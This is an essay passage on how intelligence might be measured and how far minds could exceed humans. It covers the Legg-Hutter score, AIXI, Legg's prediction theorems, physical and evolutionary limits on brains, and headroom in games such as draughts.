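All three columns describe the same program, but its progress is linear in Elo and exponential in strength, while its number of wins flattens out after year 30. Ord makes this point about chess, where people often describe progress as merely linear because they measure it in Elo. Kelly writes that there is no evidence of intelligence growing exponentially "no matter how you measure it", but chess provides such evidence if one measures strength. Anyone who predicts an exponential explosion of intelligence has the same difficulty, because "exponential" has no meaning until they choose a measure.

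A measure and its logarithm agree on whether growth has a limit, because if the measure rises without end, so does its logarithm. Other pairs of measures disagree even about that. Suppose a program's reliability on one kind of task rises from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent and then to 100 per cent. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 and then to infinity. Reliability has reached its maximum while the average number of tasks between failures has grown without limit, although both measures describe the same improvement.

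Ord applies this to the "time horizon", a measure from the AI-testing organisation METR. It estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model becomes unlikely to complete it. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. A system that reached this upper end could still have much room to improve. It might be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing.

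Ord also notes a disagreement about what to measure. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new abilities, measured by ability per unit of data, computing or built-in knowledge. On that view, a system that has learned everything on the internet may be less intelligent than a child who learns a game from two examples.

### A score that covers every task

The most ambitious attempt at one scale is the Legg-Hutter score, from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter began with an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned each part of it into mathematics:

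Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: any rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a task, including how it responds to actions and what it pays |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
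| 2^−K(μ) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect there, from 0 to 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score |

In one of their environments, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player would notice and change the guess. Almost any task, from chess to running a company, fits the same pattern of actions, observations and rewards.

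E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

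A made-up example shows how the sum works. Suppose that there were only three environments.

| Environment | Bits | Weight | Reward, chess program | Reward, simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pressing the buttons alternately pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.29 |

Although the chess program plays perfectly, it scores almost nothing, and the learner scores nearly 300 times as much without being able to play chess at all. A real description of chess would take far more than ten bits, which would widen the gap. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a trivial program that remembers which actions have earned rewards before.

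Legg and Hutter don't know where people would come on this scale, but they suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in handling information from human eyes and ears.

Two papers criticize the score. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on measuring computation, notes that it ignores the agent's own computation, so an agent that needed a billion years for each move would score the same as one that made the same moves at once. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. One possible objection to that weighting is that a short description doesn't make a task important. Pressing two buttons alternately would count for more than curing a disease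 because its description is much shorter.

### The agent at the top of the scale

The Legg-Hutter score has a maximum, and Hutter had already described the agent that reaches it, AIXI. AIXI first gives every environment in E a probability proportional to its weight. After each observation, it lowers the probability of environments that made the observation unlikely and raises the others. It then calculates the expected reward of every course of action across the remaining environments and takes the first step of the best one.

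AIXI ranks highest almost by definition. An agent's score is, in effect, its expected reward in an environment drawn at random according to the weights. AIXI uses the same weights as its starting beliefs and always chooses the action that maximises expected reward under them, so no other agent can score higher.

The agent that does best on average can still do worse than others in particular cases, as Genewein and colleagues stress. It makes the most reasonable choices, but these sometimes turn out badly. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays 20 ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying "yes" wins the note every time until the 13th, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A sensible player will have learned to say yes by then, and dies. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live.

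No computer can run AIXI exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires knowing what every shorter program eventually produces. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which ones do. Even if the weight of each environment were known, searching all possible futures would take an impossible amount of computation.

However, Leike and Hutter proved that ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, at least in a version of the score where distant rewards count for little. A program could, for example, store AIXI's first thousand moves for every possible situation in an enormous table and act arbitrarily afterwards. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no way of filling it in. Since no program reaches the maximum, there is always another that gets closer, so this scale has no most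 intelligent program, just as there is no largest number below 1.

The scale therefore has an upper limit, but any agent below it can be surpassed by another that is also below it. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the end of a continuum on which human-level AI and superintelligence are two regions. They add that known brute-force methods of approximating AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing to make steady gains in score.

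### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and so do the weights in the Legg-Hutter score. Computer scientists call the chosen language, or the idealised computer that runs it, the reference machine. Switching between two languages changes every K by at most a constant, because you can always put a fixed-length translator in front of a program. But even a 20-bit change has a large effect on the weights, since an environment whose description is 20 bits shorter in the new language gets about a million times more weight.

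Changing the reference machine does limited damage to pure prediction. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an ideal predictor makes at most a constant number of extra mistakes. It sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can correct itself. An agent, however, sees only the results of its own actions. If it begins with a strong but false belief that touching a certain door brings permanent disaster, it will never touch the door and never learn that the belief is false.

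Leike and Hutter turned this into a proof. For any fixed behaviour that a program can carry out, they constructed a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment in which departing from that behaviour even once permanently ends all reward. With this machine, AIXI keeps to the behaviour as long as the expected reward for doing so is at least modest. The resulting agent can score close to the minimum when an ordinary reference machine is used for scoring. There is also some reference machine on which a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

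Legg and Hutter had already noted in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference machine, and they expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents if one kept to simple machines. Although the machines in Leike and Hutter's proof are contrived, nobody has found a principled way to exclude all such machines. One could require a short translator to some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, a condition that any class of well-behaved machines would have to meet.

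A milder form of Kelly's objection therefore holds. All minds can be put on a single scale, but only after choosing weights for the tasks, and there is no mathematically neutral way to choose them. A country's cost of living similarly depends on what goes in the shopping basket. Economists still make useful comparisons with such indexes, particularly when prices differ so much that any sensible basket gives the same answer.

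### Why no program is the best at prediction

A short proof shows that a predictor can get every guess wrong even in the simplest kind of task, where it reads a string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. Suppose a predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. Someone who knows this rule can defeat it by working out each guess and writing down the opposite.

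| Digits so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. The majority rule gets every digit wrong, while a trivial rule, "start with 1, then guess the opposite of the last digit", gets every one right. But reversing each of the trivial rule's guesses gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which the majority rule predicts perfectly, so neither rule is better on every sequence.

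The same trick, which mathematicians call a diagonal argument, defeats any predictor that a computer can run. A program can run the predictor, reverse its guess, add that digit to the string and repeat. The string is computable, because a program produced it, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong. Another program could predict every digit correctly by generating the same string. So no computable predictor is the best on every computable sequence. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because the program can always add whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess, and the predictor will then be right no more than about half the time.

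Although every predictor has a sequence on which it always fails, any predictor can be improved. Here, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it for good. We can modify any predictor so that it continues the sequence it always failed on for as long as the digits match that sequence, and otherwise predicts as before. The new predictor learns that sequence. It also learns everything the old one could, because any other sequence eventually departs from the one we added, and after that the two predictors agree. The new predictor is therefore better by this standard, and it can be improved in the same way, without end. Each improvement may be tiny, and each makes the program longer.

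### Why powerful predictors must be complicated

Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the growth in length is unavoidable. No predictor much shorter than *n* bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, meaning every sequence that some program of at most *n* bits can generate. A predictor somewhat longer than *n* bits is enough.

The reason is the reversing trick. A program that runs a predictor and reverses its guesses is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a 500-bit predictor always fails on some sequence that a program of little more than 500 bits can generate. To learn every sequence that programs of up to a million bits can generate, a predictor must be about a million bits long, though a program of that length can still be useless.

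Legg's second result is that, for any fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, there is a level of power beyond which no predictor can be proved to have that power, even though such predictors exist. If such proofs existed at a very high level, *n*, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor in question. That program would be a short description of the predictor. But a predictor with that much power has no short description, so the proof can't exist. Legg estimates that with reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, the threshold is around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

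Legg extends both results to agents that act for rewards, because choosing good actions depends on predicting well. He infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This fits current practice, in which developers learn what a large neural network can do by testing it.

These theorems matter less for everyday tasks than they may seem to, because the sequences that only complicated predictors can learn are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, though it might take an absurdly long time. A predictor fast enough to be useful still fails on some sequences that are quick to compute, since running it and reversing each guess takes barely more computation than running it alone.

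AIXI has a short definition, and no agent can beat its average performance across tasks. This is compatible with the diagonal argument because no computer can run AIXI. Its predictions come from a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which learns every computable sequence. A sequence made by reversing each prediction would not be computable, so it would lie outside the set of tasks on which AIXI is best. The diagonal argument also concerns being the best at every task, whereas AIXI is best only on average. Legg's theorems apply to programs that can run, and among those the powerful ones are complicated and none is the best.

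### Where the ceilings might be

Whichever scale of intelligence we use, something will eventually stop a real system from improving. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling in his discussion of AI systems that design better AI systems. They differ in what it would take to get past them.

| Ceiling | What sets it | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs evidence and can't win a hopeless game | Nothing |
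| Intelligence per unit of resources | The best use of the matter and energy within reach | More matter and energy |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip | Another kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network | Another kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Knowledge that nobody has recorded, or that words can't convey | New data, such as the results of experiments |
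| Earlier limits | Weaknesses of the AI that began the process | A better starting point |

Only the first is a ceiling on intelligence itself, since the second concerns scale. Ord points out that the solar system has one of the galaxy's about 200 billion stars, and that reaching the others would take a very long time.

Genewein and colleagues list more specific limits, some of them physical. No signal travels faster than light, which is about 2.5 million times as fast as the quickest nerve signals. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound known as Landauer's principle. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which at that bound would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Its nerve cells are commonly estimated to send each other 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, so an ideal machine on the same power could erase millions of bits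 for each signal. Brains are even further from other bounds, such as those on the speed of computation and on how much information a given space can hold. More computing doesn't automatically bring more intelligence, but there is no sign in these figures that brains are close to a physical limit.

Other limits come from slow experiments and missing information. Kelly writes that if physicists were 1,000 times smarter but had no particle collider, they would learn nothing new about particles. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow quickly. If they double every two days, measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends a forecast by only about 20 days. On problems like these, a vastly better mind might do only slightly better than people, since neither could get the missing information by thinking.

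Mathematics sets further limits. For some problems, the best known methods amount to trying nearly every combination, so each extra item doubles the work, and a machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more items in the same time. These limits usually describe the worst case, however, and good approximations are often much easier to find. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

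None of these limits is known to lie near the human level. The physical ones are far above it. The logical ones apply to every computer, however capable, so they don't mark any particular level of ability. Human ability depends on the energy a body can spare, the size of a skull and the problems our ancestors had to solve, and none of these sets the physical or logical limits. Kelly argues that intelligence must be finite because everything else in nature is. He may be right, but the limit could still be far above the human level. Speed is also finite, for example, yet light travels more than 20 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter.

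Machines might face a logical limit that people don't if human thinking uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on such processes. The proposal is highly controversial, and even if it is right, it restricts only computers, so another kind of mind might still surpass ours.

According to Genewein and colleagues, it is also hard to infer from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. Of the ceilings on Ord's list, training data is the most likely to lie near the human level, because people wrote so much of it. That would limit only one way of building minds.

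## Why might humans rank low among possible minds?

The idea that many minds might rank above ours predates computers. In 1689 the philosopher John Locke argued in *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, that there are probably far more species above us than beneath us. He observed that living things differ by small steps all the way down from people to the simplest matter, and he supposed that similar steps lead up from people towards God. He expected more steps above than below because people are much further from infinite perfection than from nothing.

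In the 1730s, the poet Alexander Pope imagined superior beings who watched a mortal work out the laws of nature and "showed a Newton as we show an ape" (*Essay on Man, Epistle II*). Immanuel Kant quoted these lines in 1755, when he speculated about the inhabitants of other planets. He thought living things were made of finer matter the further they were from the sun, and that finer matter allowed quicker thought. The people of Saturn would therefore surpass us, those of Mercury would be duller, and humans would rank in the middle.

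Kant's physics was wrong, and Locke's argument depends on the existence of God and of a scale of beings without gaps. Later writers have relied instead on evidence from evolution and engineering.

### Yudkowsky's scale

People mostly deal with other people, so they tend to imagine intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, draws a longer line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, the last two close together, and the line continues far to the right of Einstein. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so Yudkowsky considers the distance between them tiny "in the space of brain designs" compared with the distance from either to a chimpanzee.

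Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was right that Einstein's brain was built much like anyone else's, but Hofstadter was right about performance, because Einstein produced general relativity and most people produce no new physics. A small difference in design can make a large difference in performance. Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men in the diagram apart, which is surely true but doesn't show that the difference between them is small. Someone who has never played chess can't tell a club player from the world champion, even though the champion would win nearly every game.

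The diagram also can't show how far the line should extend, since Yudkowsky chose its length. It is useful mainly because it removes a bad reason for putting Einstein near the end, namely that he is the cleverest person most of us can think of.

### The first species to build a civilisation

Bostrom has a better reason for placing humans low. We are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", wrote Bostrom in *Science AMA series*, a 2014 question-and-answer session on the website Reddit. He thinks we filled that role because we got there first, and that we are in no sense ideally suited to it. *How intelligent are we?* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, sets out the reasoning, which comes to this:

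1. Over millions of years, natural selection gradually made our ancestors more intelligent.
2. A species needs some minimum level of intelligence to build a civilisation.
3. Once it reaches that level, it builds one so quickly that its brain has no time to evolve much further.
4. Therefore, when its members first wonder how intelligent they are, they are still only slightly above the minimum.

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago. If intelligence had risen steadily since then, only 0.2 per cent of the rise would have happened in the 12,000 or so years since farming began, which include everything from the first cities to the first computers.

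### The delay before farming

The third step is the weak point. The oldest known remains of *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco, are about 315,000 years old, according to *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence*. The braincases were already within today's range of sizes, as *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* reports. If these people were intelligent enough to build a civilisation, some 300,000 years passed before their descendants began to build one, about 25 times as long as the time since then.

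Changes in climate explain part of the delay. According to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, the rapid climate swings of the last ice age eased rather abruptly about 11,700 years ago, and the world became warmer and wetter. *Uncooling the planet* adds that ice-age air held too little carbon dioxide for the ancestors of crops such as wheat to grow well, so planting them offered little advantage over gathering food. *Let's go fishing* counts at least eleven regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals, beginning around the end of the ice age, though researchers still don't agree on why.

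That timing suggests that the intelligence needed for farming had evolved long before. People in New Guinea invented farming independently, after their ancestors had lived apart from most of humanity for around 40,000 years. The separate populations that invented farming probably all inherited the ability from common ancestors who lived at least 50,000 years ago, because it would be a strange coincidence if so many had each evolved it at about the same time.

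But climate can't explain everything, because *Homo sapiens* didn't farm during an earlier warm period, between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago. Perhaps their brains weren't yet capable of it. The Moroccan skulls were long, while ours are round, which suggests that the shape of the brain, and possibly the way it worked, kept evolving. Or perhaps people were intelligent enough, but there were too few of them and they had accumulated too little knowledge.

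The delay before civilisation was short by the standards of evolution. Even 300,000 years is only 5 per cent of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If intelligence had risen steadily over that time, humans would have overshot the minimum needed for civilisation by no more than 5 per cent of the distance between that common ancestor and ourselves. But the rate was not steady. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* describes brains growing faster from about 113,000 years ago and then shrinking modestly in modern humans. If intelligence rose in bursts, humans could have overshot the minimum by more, even during a short delay. Humans are probably nearer the minimum than a random point on the scale would be, but this evidence is too weak to show that they are the "stupidest possible" species that could build a civilisation.

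### How much room is above the minimum?

Even if humans had only the minimum intelligence needed to produce a civilisation, we would not know how much higher intelligence could go. Technically Exists says this minimum is unlikely to also be the highest level that physics permits. That is plausible, but the minimum could still be only slightly below the highest level.

Other firsts have sometimes been far from the limit of what was possible and sometimes close to it. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at an airspeed of roughly 50 kilometres an hour, not much more than it needed to stay up. Jet aircraft later flew about 70 times as fast. When Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, in 1954, he also beat the threshold narrowly, by 0.6 seconds. But Hicham El Guerrouj's 1999 record was only about 7 per cent faster. Bannister was near the limit of what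 human legs can do, while the Wrights had a weak engine and a wooden frame that later designers could replace. To know which case intelligence resembles more, we have to look at what limits brains.

### What limits a brain

Brains are made of slow parts. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and many are far slower. Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a nerve cell needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing. An ordinary processor carries out billions of operations a second. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about AI, estimates that a brain can quickly complete at most about 100 steps in a row. Someone who recognises a face in half a second, for example, has time for 100 steps of five milliseconds each. Brains compensate by doing an enormous number of things at once, which helps with recognising faces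 but not with long calculations in which each step depends on the one before.

Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, has room for only about four unrelated items. This is why multiplying two three-digit numbers in the head is so hard, even for people who know how to do it.

Human output is also slow. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. In one of their examples, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister estimated that the senses take in around a billion bits a second. Typing out one second's worth of that information would take about three years without a break.

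This figure measures how much information a brain puts out and is a poor guide to the quality of that output. A chess player choosing among 32 legal moves conveys only five bits, whether the choice is brilliant or terrible.

It is hard to improve a brain in one respect without making it worse in another. In a nerve fibre without insulation, the speed of a signal rises with the square root of the fibre's diameter, so doubling the speed requires a fibre four times as thick, with 16 times the volume. Thicker fibres leave less room for nerve cells. A bigger brain has room for more cells, but signals have further to travel, and the baby's head still has to fit through the birth canal. The human brain also uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, though it makes up only about 2 per cent of its weight. A mutation that slightly improved reasoning but made starvation more likely in a bad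 winter would probably have died out.

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* asks whether these conflicts impose a physical limit on any intelligence made of nerve cells, in humans or any other species, and they may well do so. A sceptic could add that natural selection has had a very long time to find easy improvements, so the ones that never evolved probably have hidden drawbacks. But how much those drawbacks mattered to selection depended on conditions in which people often went hungry and gave birth without surgeons. Selection also favoured traits that led to more surviving children, which are not necessarily the traits that make someone good at physics.

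There may be room for improvement even within the present human design. Bostrom suggests that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, according to *SRG 4*, another of the reading group's guides to his book. Suppose that 1,000 genetic variants affected intelligence equally and each person had an even chance of getting the better version of each. The average person would have 500 of the better versions, the top person in eight billion would have about 600, and nobody would come near 1,000. In reality, some variants that help one ability harm another, and the benefits may stop adding up long before anyone has them all. Still, it would be surprising if the best combination that has occurred so far were the best one possible.

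### What a machine can do that a brain can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. The first two columns below describe these advantages. The third column, which is not part of their list, classifies each one using Bostrom's distinction between superiority in speed, numbers and quality.

| Advantage | Example | What improves |
|---|---|---|
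| Faster input and output | Reading a shelf of reports in seconds | Speed |
| Faster internal processing | Running the same program on a quicker chip | Speed |
| Larger working memory | Keeping a whole book in view while revising one line | Speed, and perhaps quality |
| Freedom from particular hardware | Moving to a larger computer without starting again | Nothing directly |
| Exact copying | Turning one trained expert into a thousand | Numbers |
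| Sharing experience | Letting every copy learn from one copy's mistake | Numbers, and perhaps quality |

Most of these would make minds faster or more numerous without improving any single thought, so they don't show that thinking itself could be much better than ours.

Working memory is the best candidate for a real difference in quality. Suppose a proof depends on a relation among 20 conditions. A person can write down all 20 but can consider only a few together, and so may never notice the relation. A mind that held all 20 at once might see it immediately.

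Differences in quality between minds may come down to differences in speed and memory, but calling them "only speed" is misleading when they are very large. With enough paper and time, a patient clerk can follow the instructions of any computer program, and so could eventually produce whatever a larger mind running on a computer produces. But if the computer performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the clerk performs one, copying a single second of its computation would take the clerk about 32 million years. Even then, the clerk, who only follows rules, might not notice the relation that the larger mind noticed.

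Yudkowsky ranks improvements to minds as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". He has a good argument for ranking quantity lowest. One fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but ten slow ones can't always do the work of the fast one, because some steps have to wait for others. He therefore expects more from researchers with four times the brain size than from four times as many researchers, though he admits to "considerable handwaving". The evidence from people that brain size matters is weak. Brain volume correlates with general intelligence at about 0.3, so it accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation, and childhood nutrition and other influences may explain some of that.

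*Plenty of Room Above Us* includes two more advantages that concern quality directly. Engineers could build machines that avoid common human errors by reasoning more nearly according to the laws of probability, and machines could examine and edit their own workings. Both remain possible in principle, but neither has turned out to be as easy as the chapter implies. Today's leading models picked up some human errors from their training text. A model's billions of numbers can be inspected, but neither people nor the model itself can yet interpret most of them.

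A brain's limits may even have benefits. Genewein and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, simple models of the world because they can convey only 10 bits a second and so have to work out what matters. A machine that can send everything may never need to do this. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions to some degree, but are unsure whether this is enough. They also point out that computing with continuous physical quantities, as brains partly do, could use less energy than digital computing.

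### Humans and chimpanzees

The difference between humans and chimpanzees is the usual example of a large gap in quality of intelligence that already exists. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly three times the chimpanzee's 28 billion, and the general layout is much the same. Yet people have written symphonies and walked on the moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing close to either. If such a modest biological change made so much difference, another of similar size might produce minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of chimpanzees.

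The number of nerve cells in a brain can't fully explain intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for controlling movement. In the cerebral cortex, which is more closely tied to reasoning, people have about 16 billion and elephants fewer than 6 billion. But the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has an estimated 37 billion there. Yudkowsky infers that the important difference between people and chimpanzees lies mostly in how the brain processes information. He argues that if quadrupling the brain size of an early ape-like ancestor had been enough to produce human intelligence, humans would have evolved much sooner.

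This doesn't fit well with his diagram. He places Einstein beside the village idiot because their brains have nearly the same design, but the chimpanzee comparison is impressive because a fairly small change in design came with a huge change in results. If small changes can do that, similarity in design is a poor guide to similarity in ability. But the same fact also partly supports him, because a mind far above ours might also need only a fairly small change in design.

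### How much of the difference is culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others think our species dominates the planet because of accumulated culture more than the reasoning power of individuals. Nobody invented the moon rocket alone, for example. Its builders relied on knowledge that each generation had learned from earlier ones and added to.

One of his examples is the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia in 1860 and 1861. After their supplies ran out, both men died in country where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but didn't prepare it in the ways that make it safe. Burke and Wills had brains as good as those of the people around them, but lacked the knowledge those people had built up over many generations.

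In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were far better at tasks such as copying a solution that someone had just shown them. Children that young have much of their mental development ahead of them, so the result doesn't prove that adults reason no better than chimpanzees, but it does suggest that a talent for learning from others appears early and sets people apart.

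A simple calculation shows how a small improvement in that talent could have enormous effects. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of new knowledge and passes on a fixed share, *r*, of everything it knows. The total stops growing at 1/(1 − *r*) units, when each generation's discoveries only replace what it fails to pass on.

| Share passed on | Total knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 units |
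| 90% | 10 units |
| 99% | 100 units |
| 99.9% | 1,000 units |

People in the last row know 500 times as much as people in the first because they lose less knowledge, not because they are better at discovering things. This could also help explain why farming took so long to appear. A group that starts with no knowledge and retains 99.9 per cent of what it knows each generation needs about 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years, to reach two-thirds of its final total.

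Culture needs a suitable brain. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to talk. But if the decisive change was that knowledge began to accumulate, it can happen only once. The gap between chimpanzees and people would then be weak evidence of what further improvements in brains could achieve, because there may be no similar threshold above us.

A language model absorbs much of human culture during training, so it starts with what our ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years to acquire. We should therefore not expect it to repeat the leap from chimpanzee to human merely by becoming somewhat better at reasoning. But if culture is what made people powerful, then copying and sharing look much more important than they did in the table of advantages. A person spends 20 years learning a small part of what others know, and most of that is lost when they die, whereas a copy of an AI system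 keeps everything the original learned. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent systems would eventually develop much faster than ours, because people have to compress what they know into speech or writing, which others then have to interpret.

Perfect copying preserves mistakes as faithfully as discoveries, though, and identical experts can't correct one another as varied ones can.

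If Henrich is right that most of what impresses us about people comes from thousands of years of shared work, then one unaided person is a less remarkable thinker than our technology suggests. If we credit culture for the moon landing, we can't easily also use it as evidence that human intelligence is close to the maximum.

### Counting possible minds

In a 1984 essay, the philosopher Aaron Sloman urged researchers to study the whole "space of possible minds", of which human and animal minds are only a part. He rejected the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without, and expected many kinds of division. In 2016, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan drew a simple map of such a space, with one axis for how human-like a being is and another for its capacity for consciousness. Most of the map is far from humans, and it has room for beings that are conscious but very unlike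 us. Shanahan's map was about consciousness, so a map of intelligence would need other axes.

Yudkowsky uses the number of possible minds to warn against generalising from people. Programs of a trillion bits alone could describe up to 2 to the power of a trillion minds. A claim about all possible minds, such as "no mind could be much more intelligent than a human", could therefore be false in an immense number of cases. But a huge number of candidates doesn't guarantee an exception. For example, none of the infinitely many even numbers above two is prime.

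Whether humans rank low in so large a space depends on how we count the minds in it, because "low" means that most minds are higher. People rank near the top among all the animals that have ever lived, most of them tiny, but, if Bostrom is right, near the bottom among species able to build a civilisation. If we instead chose programs by tossing a coin for each bit, almost all of them would crash, stop or repeat themselves forever. If such programs count as minds at all, people are vastly more intelligent than the average one.

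Excluding useless programs isn't enough to determine where humans rank among possible minds. If intelligence came in ten levels, with humans on the fourth and working designs at every level, the human rank would still depend on how many of those designs were at each level.

| Number of working designs | Share of minds above the human level |
|---|---|
| The same at every level | 60% |
| Three times as many at each higher level | 99.9% |
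| A third as many at each higher level | 1.2% |

Nobody knows whether the second or third row is nearer the truth. One could argue for the second because a more capable mind can have more parts, which can be arranged in more ways, or equally for the third because fewer arrangements work at higher levels. Locke's argument had the same gap. He concluded that there were more species above us because there was more distance above us, which follows only if the steps are about equally spaced.

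In all three rows, though, the same six levels lie above the human one. An engineer trying to build a very capable mind doesn't have to pick a design at random, just as an aircraft designer doesn't pick at random from all possible arrangements of metal, nearly all of which couldn't fly. A single design far above the human level would show that people are not near the top, even if a trillion other designs were far below the human level.

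## How much better than the best humans is it possible to be?

A mind far above the human level at one task might have no lead at another. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful adult at noughts and crosses, whereas free chess software easily beats the world champion.

*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) says that choosing lunch from a menu and writing down a phone number have little headroom, since people already get most of the available value. A machine could still do these tasks faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts thinks many other tasks have much more headroom but has seen no careful count of them, so we have to consider headroom task by task.

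To measure exactly how far the best humans are from perfect, we need to know what perfect performance is. Nobody knows this for most tasks, but researchers have worked it out for a few games that people play seriously.

### Draughts

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A program that follows their proof never loses. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so their computers worked backwards from finished games to find the result of perfect play for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then followed lines of play from the opening until they reached one of those positions.

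The best humans had come close to perfect play. Grandmasters had believed for decades that the game was a draw, and when Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of the proof with human analysis, they found only unimportant human errors. They credit Marion Tinsley, the greatest player in the game's history, with just three losses between 1950 and 1991. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) counts seven between 1950 and 1995, out of tens of thousands of games. The longer period includes his 1992 match against Schaeffer's program Chinook, which Tinsley won with four wins, two losses and 33 draws.

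Tinsley's career record may overstate his skill, because many of his opponents were too weak to exploit a mistake. Chinook exploited two in 39 games, and a perfect opponent might have exploited more. But even a perfect opponent can only draw against a player who makes no losing mistakes, and Tinsley seems to have made very few.

### Poker

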